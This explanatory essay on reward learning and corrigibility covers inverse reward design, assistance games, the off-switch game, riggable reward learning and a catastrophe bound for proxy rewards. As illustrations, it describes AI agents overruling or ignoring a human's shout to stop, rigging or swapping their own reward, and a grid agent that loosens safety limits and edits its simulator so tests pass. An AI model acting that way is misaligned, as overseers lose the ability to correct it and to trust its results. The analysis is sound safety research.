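Suppose Anna's delivery robot can take a short route across a meadow or a long one by road. It has never crossed the meadow, and two equally likely reward functions fit everything it has observed. Either Anna doesn't mind the robot crossing the meadow, or she is growing rare orchids there. The robot can also ask her, which lowers the reward by 1.

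| | Anna doesn't mind | Anna grows orchids | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | −20 | −5 |
| Long route | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ask, if the answer separates the rewards | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Ask, if no answer can | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After a useful answer, the robot takes the short route if Anna doesn't mind and the long one if she does. The answer is worth 8 − 6 = 2, so the robot should ask whenever the penalty for asking is below 2. If no answer can distinguish between the possible rewards, asking only incurs the penalty of 1, and the robot does better to take the long route straight away.

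The value of asking also depends on what the robot already believes and on how reliable Anna is. If asking lowers the reward by 1, it is the best choice only when the probability of orchids is between about 4% and 75%. If the two rewards are equally likely but Anna gives the wrong answer one time in 15, asking has an expected reward of 6, the same as the long route.

### A written reward as evidence

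Designers usually adjust a reward function until the system behaves well in the settings they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants in those settings, not as a definition of it. Here the written reward may differ from the designer's own because the designer is limited, whereas Sorg's designer wrote a different reward because her agent was limited.

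The method assumes that a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w be the true weights and w̃ the ones she wrote. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals of a robot that follows w̃ in the training environment, so that w·φ̃ is the true reward it earns there. The probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(βw·φ̃), where β measures how good she is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule,

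P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w),

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written.

For example, a training map has a dirt path and a shorter grass path, and the designer's reward sends the robot along the dirt path. If she dislikes grass, the dirt path is worth 2 more to her. If she doesn't, the grass path is worth 1 more. Suppose she could only have written a reward that led to one path or the other. With β = 1, the probability that she writes a reward leading to the dirt path is 88% if she dislikes grass and 27% if she doesn't. A robot that began with even odds now assigns a 77% probability to her disliking grass.

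The map has no lava, so the robot takes the same path whatever weight the reward gives lava. The robot's belief about lava therefore does not change, and a zero weight for lava in the written reward is no evidence that the designer is indifferent to it.

Z(w) is hard to compute because it requires solving a separate planning problem for each possible reward. One approximation is to predict the robot's behavior in training under the written reward, treat that behavior as β expert demonstrations, and run maximum-entropy IRL on them. This method has the same ambiguity as IRL, but the robot can use the ambiguity as a warning about where to be careful.

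Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but one read lava as the target in testing. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy numbers for each square. The designer set rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist.

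Robots that used inverse reward design and planned cautiously entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. This was also true in the harder version when the designer fitted her reward directly to the 50 numbers. When she first trained a classifier to label each square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The designers were simulated, so the experiment doesn't test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes the method assumes.

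### Averages and worst cases

A robot that has a probability for each possible reward function still needs a rule for choosing a plan. The usual rule is to maximise the average reward, but this gives the same plan as a single reward function with the average weights. If lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, its average is 0, so the robot has no reason to avoid driving through it. The Lavaland robots instead drew a sample of reward functions and chose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

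Like a rule that protects the worst-off person, the worst-case rule depends on zero points that the data often don't determine. Suppose we add 100 to both routes under the orchid reward, which doesn't change Anna's preferences. The short route's reward is now 10 or 80, and the long route's is 6 or 106. The long route's average is still higher by 11. But the worst case is now 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so the rule sends the robot across the orchids.

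Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points for zero reward, and the average features from training worked best. They think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps. They acknowledge that a cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and expect that asking the designer questions will be an important part of the remedy.

### Assistance games

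An assistance game, originally called cooperative IRL, makes learning from the person part of the robot's task. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the model in 2016 for cases like Paul's coffee. The human and the robot share a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, their actions a_H and a_R, and a parameter θ for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ, but both know the prior probability of each possible value.

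The robot continues to serve Anna as it updates its beliefs about θ. It needs no separate bonus for asking questions, because it already asks when the answer is likely to raise Anna's reward by more than asking reduces it.

What the robot can learn depends on how it expects Anna to behave. Standard IRL assumes the expert acts as if nobody were watching, which is often a poor way to teach. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

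Suppose θ = 0.49. An expert would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better by departing from expert behaviour, even though the robot assumes she is acting as an expert. In simulated navigation tasks, demonstrations chosen to teach also led to better results than expert demonstrations.

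Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that the expert assumption can leave a person unable to correct a robot. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes. One shape needs its next block at the side. The other needs a block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the robot gives the side-only shape a prior probability of b, then seeing a block at the side can raise this to at most

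2b / (1 + b).

With b = 0.25, the limit is 0.4. The robot continues with the wrong shape, and the person cannot make any move that prevents this, however rational the robot assumes she is.

Their remedy is a robot that expects people to choose informative moves. To this robot, a block at the side indicates the side-only shape, because someone who wants the other shape would put her block on top to avoid confusion. They prove that this approach solves a class of games exactly, whereas assistance games are intractable in general. They argue that such a robot gives people more control even if its model of them is inaccurate. But someone who wants the other shape and isn't thinking about the robot will put her block at the side half the time, and the robot will then misread her.

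Anna can also correct the robot by stopping it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) considers a robot that can act, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or let a person decide. If the road is closed, crossing the meadow is worth −5 on average. If the robot leaves the decision to Anna and she makes no mistakes, she allows the crossing only when it is worth 10, which raises the average to 5.

The case for deferring weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it is 90% sure that Anna doesn't mind, crossing is worth 7 on average. Deferring is worth 9 − 11e, where e is the probability that she decides wrongly, so the robot should overrule her if e is above about 18%. If it is certain, it should overrule anyone who makes any mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when a person is fallible, a robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what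 that person wants.

### Influencing the answer

A system that learns its reward while it acts may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as a reward function. The banker reward function gives 10 for being a banker, and the doctor reward function gives 1 for being a doctor.

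Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* if the agent's choices can change the reward function it expects to end up with. For example, if a child learns which career to pursue by asking one parent, and the mother always says "banker" while the father always says "doctor", the child chooses the reward by choosing whom to ask. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the reward depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can't change. This would be true of the child's process if the parents were certain to agree, because asking either one would reveal what both think.

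A riggable process can lead an agent to choose an action that lowers its payoff under every reward it might adopt. Suppose asking the mother reduces the payoff by 1 under both rewards. The child still asks her, because it then gets 10 − 1 = 9, rather than the 1 it would get after asking the father.

An agent may also avoid learning the correct reward. In a small grid world, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor" if asked. Until it asked, though, it gave the banker and doctor rewards a probability of one half each, so it took the banker's money without asking, for an apparent reward of 4.9. Under the correct doctor reward, it earned −0.1.

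An agent may still be able to manipulate its reward even if it can't change the odds of each possible reward. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. If it can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win before the toss, each still has a probability of one half. But the agent would then be rewarded when its opponent wins, so it will make the swap and lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

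Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the reward as the one the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy, such as going straight to the mother to ask her. The agent then gains nothing by avoiding her, and it doesn't need to ask if it already knows what she would say. But the designer has to define "asking" and "mother" in advance. They warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the flexibility that lets people correct mistakes also makes manipulation possible.

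In theory, an assistance game avoids this, because θ is fixed before the robot acts and the robot updates by Bayes' rule. If a leading question would make Anna say "I don't mind" whatever she wants, the robot learns nothing from the answer. But if the designers program the robot to believe her answers, it will value the leading question at 10 − 1 = 9 and a neutral one at 7, even though the real average payoff from asking the leading question is −6.

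### When there is nothing left to learn

Uncertainty gives a robot a reason to consult people only while they can tell it something useful. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute about this between the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. MIRI argued that the Berkeley group's approach won't work, because an AI system that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them.

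Unidentifiable rewards make the problem worse because the system can finish learning and still be very uncertain about the reward. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post about Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, compares general relativity with a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as relativity predicts. No evidence can change the relative probability of the two theories, but this is harmless because they make the same predictions. However, rival accounts of a person's preferences, like those of Sam's lunches, call for different actions.

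Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that Anna grows orchids. The short route is worth 7 on average, so the robot sets off across the meadow. Anna shouts at it to stop. If the shout is equally likely under both of the robot's explanations of Anna, its estimate stays at 10% and it keeps going.

One reply is that the robot is making no mistake given its beliefs, because if the shout carries no information, stopping would lower Anna's expected reward. A commenter in the discussion *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* agrees that uncertainty matters only while there is something left to learn, but doesn't find the objection about deference very compelling.

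I think this reply is right about the mathematics but doesn't remove the danger. Most people would take the shout as strong evidence that Anna minds. A robot that doesn't take it that way is probably using a bad model of her, and it can't discover this from inside the model. Designers can reduce the risk by supplying a normative assumption, such as that people usually mean what they shout. If they want the robot to stop even when it has nothing to learn, they need to require that separately, because the value of information gives it no reason to stop in that case.

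### When every candidate is wrong

The robot's candidates may also all be wrong in the same way. Suppose the road passes a school and Anna would hate a robot there, so the long route is really worth −50. Under both candidates, it is worth 6. The robot is unsure about the meadow but not about the road, so it never asks about the road. The 2022 post on deference makes the same point with an AI that is unsure only about people's favourite colour. The AI fills the universe with paperclips in the colour it thinks people most likely prefer.

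Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design can't be expected to work unless the candidate reward functions include a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If a robot in Lavaland saw only the colour values of each square, probably no weighted sum of them would be close to the true reward. *The Specification Trap* (2025) goes further, objecting that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one.

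Measuring disagreement between candidates doesn't solve this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers an action's score when several value estimates, or several annotators, disagree about it. It assumes that a function of this disagreement bounds the error in the reward. That assumption fails for Anna's robot, because its candidates agree perfectly about the road.

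Adding more candidate rewards helps, but if every possible action is terrible under at least one of them, the worst-case rule can't be used to choose an action. Averaging over the candidates still works, but the result then depends on how probable the designer thinks each strange candidate is.

A designer can also choose the reward's terms more carefully before asking anyone to weigh them. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, start from a list of aims and ask repeatedly why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction", for example, both serve "minimise time", which the designer can measure as trip duration. Their method then keeps every set of weights that fits the person's choices so far and picks each new comparison to cut the remaining range of possible weights roughly in half. For a given precision, the number of comparisons needed grows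 only slightly faster than the number of terms.

The method never asks a question that earlier answers have already settled, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but conflicting answers can also warn that the reward is missing something. If Anna cares about schools and the reward has no term for them, a repeated or redundant question might expose the gap, but this method wouldn't ask it.

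### Optimising an imperfect objective

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a designer would need an impractical amount of information to avoid these difficulties by writing one good-enough reward for a very capable agent.

In their model, a designer's true reward r\* gives each outcome a number from −1 to 1. The agent gets a proxy r̂, which the designer fixes in advance, and then finds the policy that maximises r̂ with full knowledge of the environment. They compare its performance with two baselines:

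- An *uninformed policy* reflects no knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot with an untrained network just falls over, which is useless but does little harm.
- An *uninformed reward* reflects no knowledge of what the designer wants. A superintelligent agent that maximises one would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary standard, which is likely to be far worse.

A catastrophe is a result below a threshold V between these baselines. Let v be roughly the value of optimising the best uninformed reward, with an allowance for its variability. To stay above the threshold, r̂ must contain at least

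D(V, v) / p

bits of information about r\*. Here p is the highest probability, over all outcomes, that a capable agent aiming for a particular outcome could bring it about. The quantity D measures how far apart V and v are:

D(V, v) = V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)).

The bound divides by p because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable. If only one in a billion is attainable, she has to identify about a billion safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that the agent can reach one of them. With V = 0.5 and v = 0.01, D is about 2.3, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. That requires at least as many comparisons between two options, since each supplies at most one bit. If p were one in a thousand, the bound would be 2,300.

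So the size of the bound depends on assumptions about the world. The theorem assumes that the reward of each outcome is independent of the rewards of other outcomes and of what is attainable. But in practice, people value similar outcomes similarly, so someone who objects to one blackout will object to most others.

Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a version of the result in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. Here p refers to reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that p may be just as small, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. That seems plausible for narrow groups, but if a broad group such as "the power stays on and nobody is hurt" were almost always attainable, p would be close to 1 and the bound would be only a few bits. How much the result matters in practice therefore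 depends on how far a system can generalise from the outcomes people have judged.

They illustrate the danger with a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can forbid both tricks once she knows about them, but she can't list every trick in advance.

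Their first recommendation is to limit the agent's capabilities. They prove that for any amount of information above zero, some proxy with no more than that amount does better than the best uninformed policy, if the agent optimises it gently enough. The result requires that the best uninformed policies don't always turn out equally well. Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or using the RLHF penalty. The theorem doesn't specify how gentle the optimisation should be, and the limits also reduce what the system can achieve.

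They also recommend that the agent keep learning what people want while it acts, by asking questions and receiving feedback. Their impossibility result assumes that the designer fixes the proxy in advance, so it doesn't cover this case, but they leave open when continued learning would prevent a catastrophe. Continued learning would also make Armstrong and colleagues' problem relevant again, because an agent that can ask the grid's operators which outages matter may also learn which way of asking gets it an easier objective.
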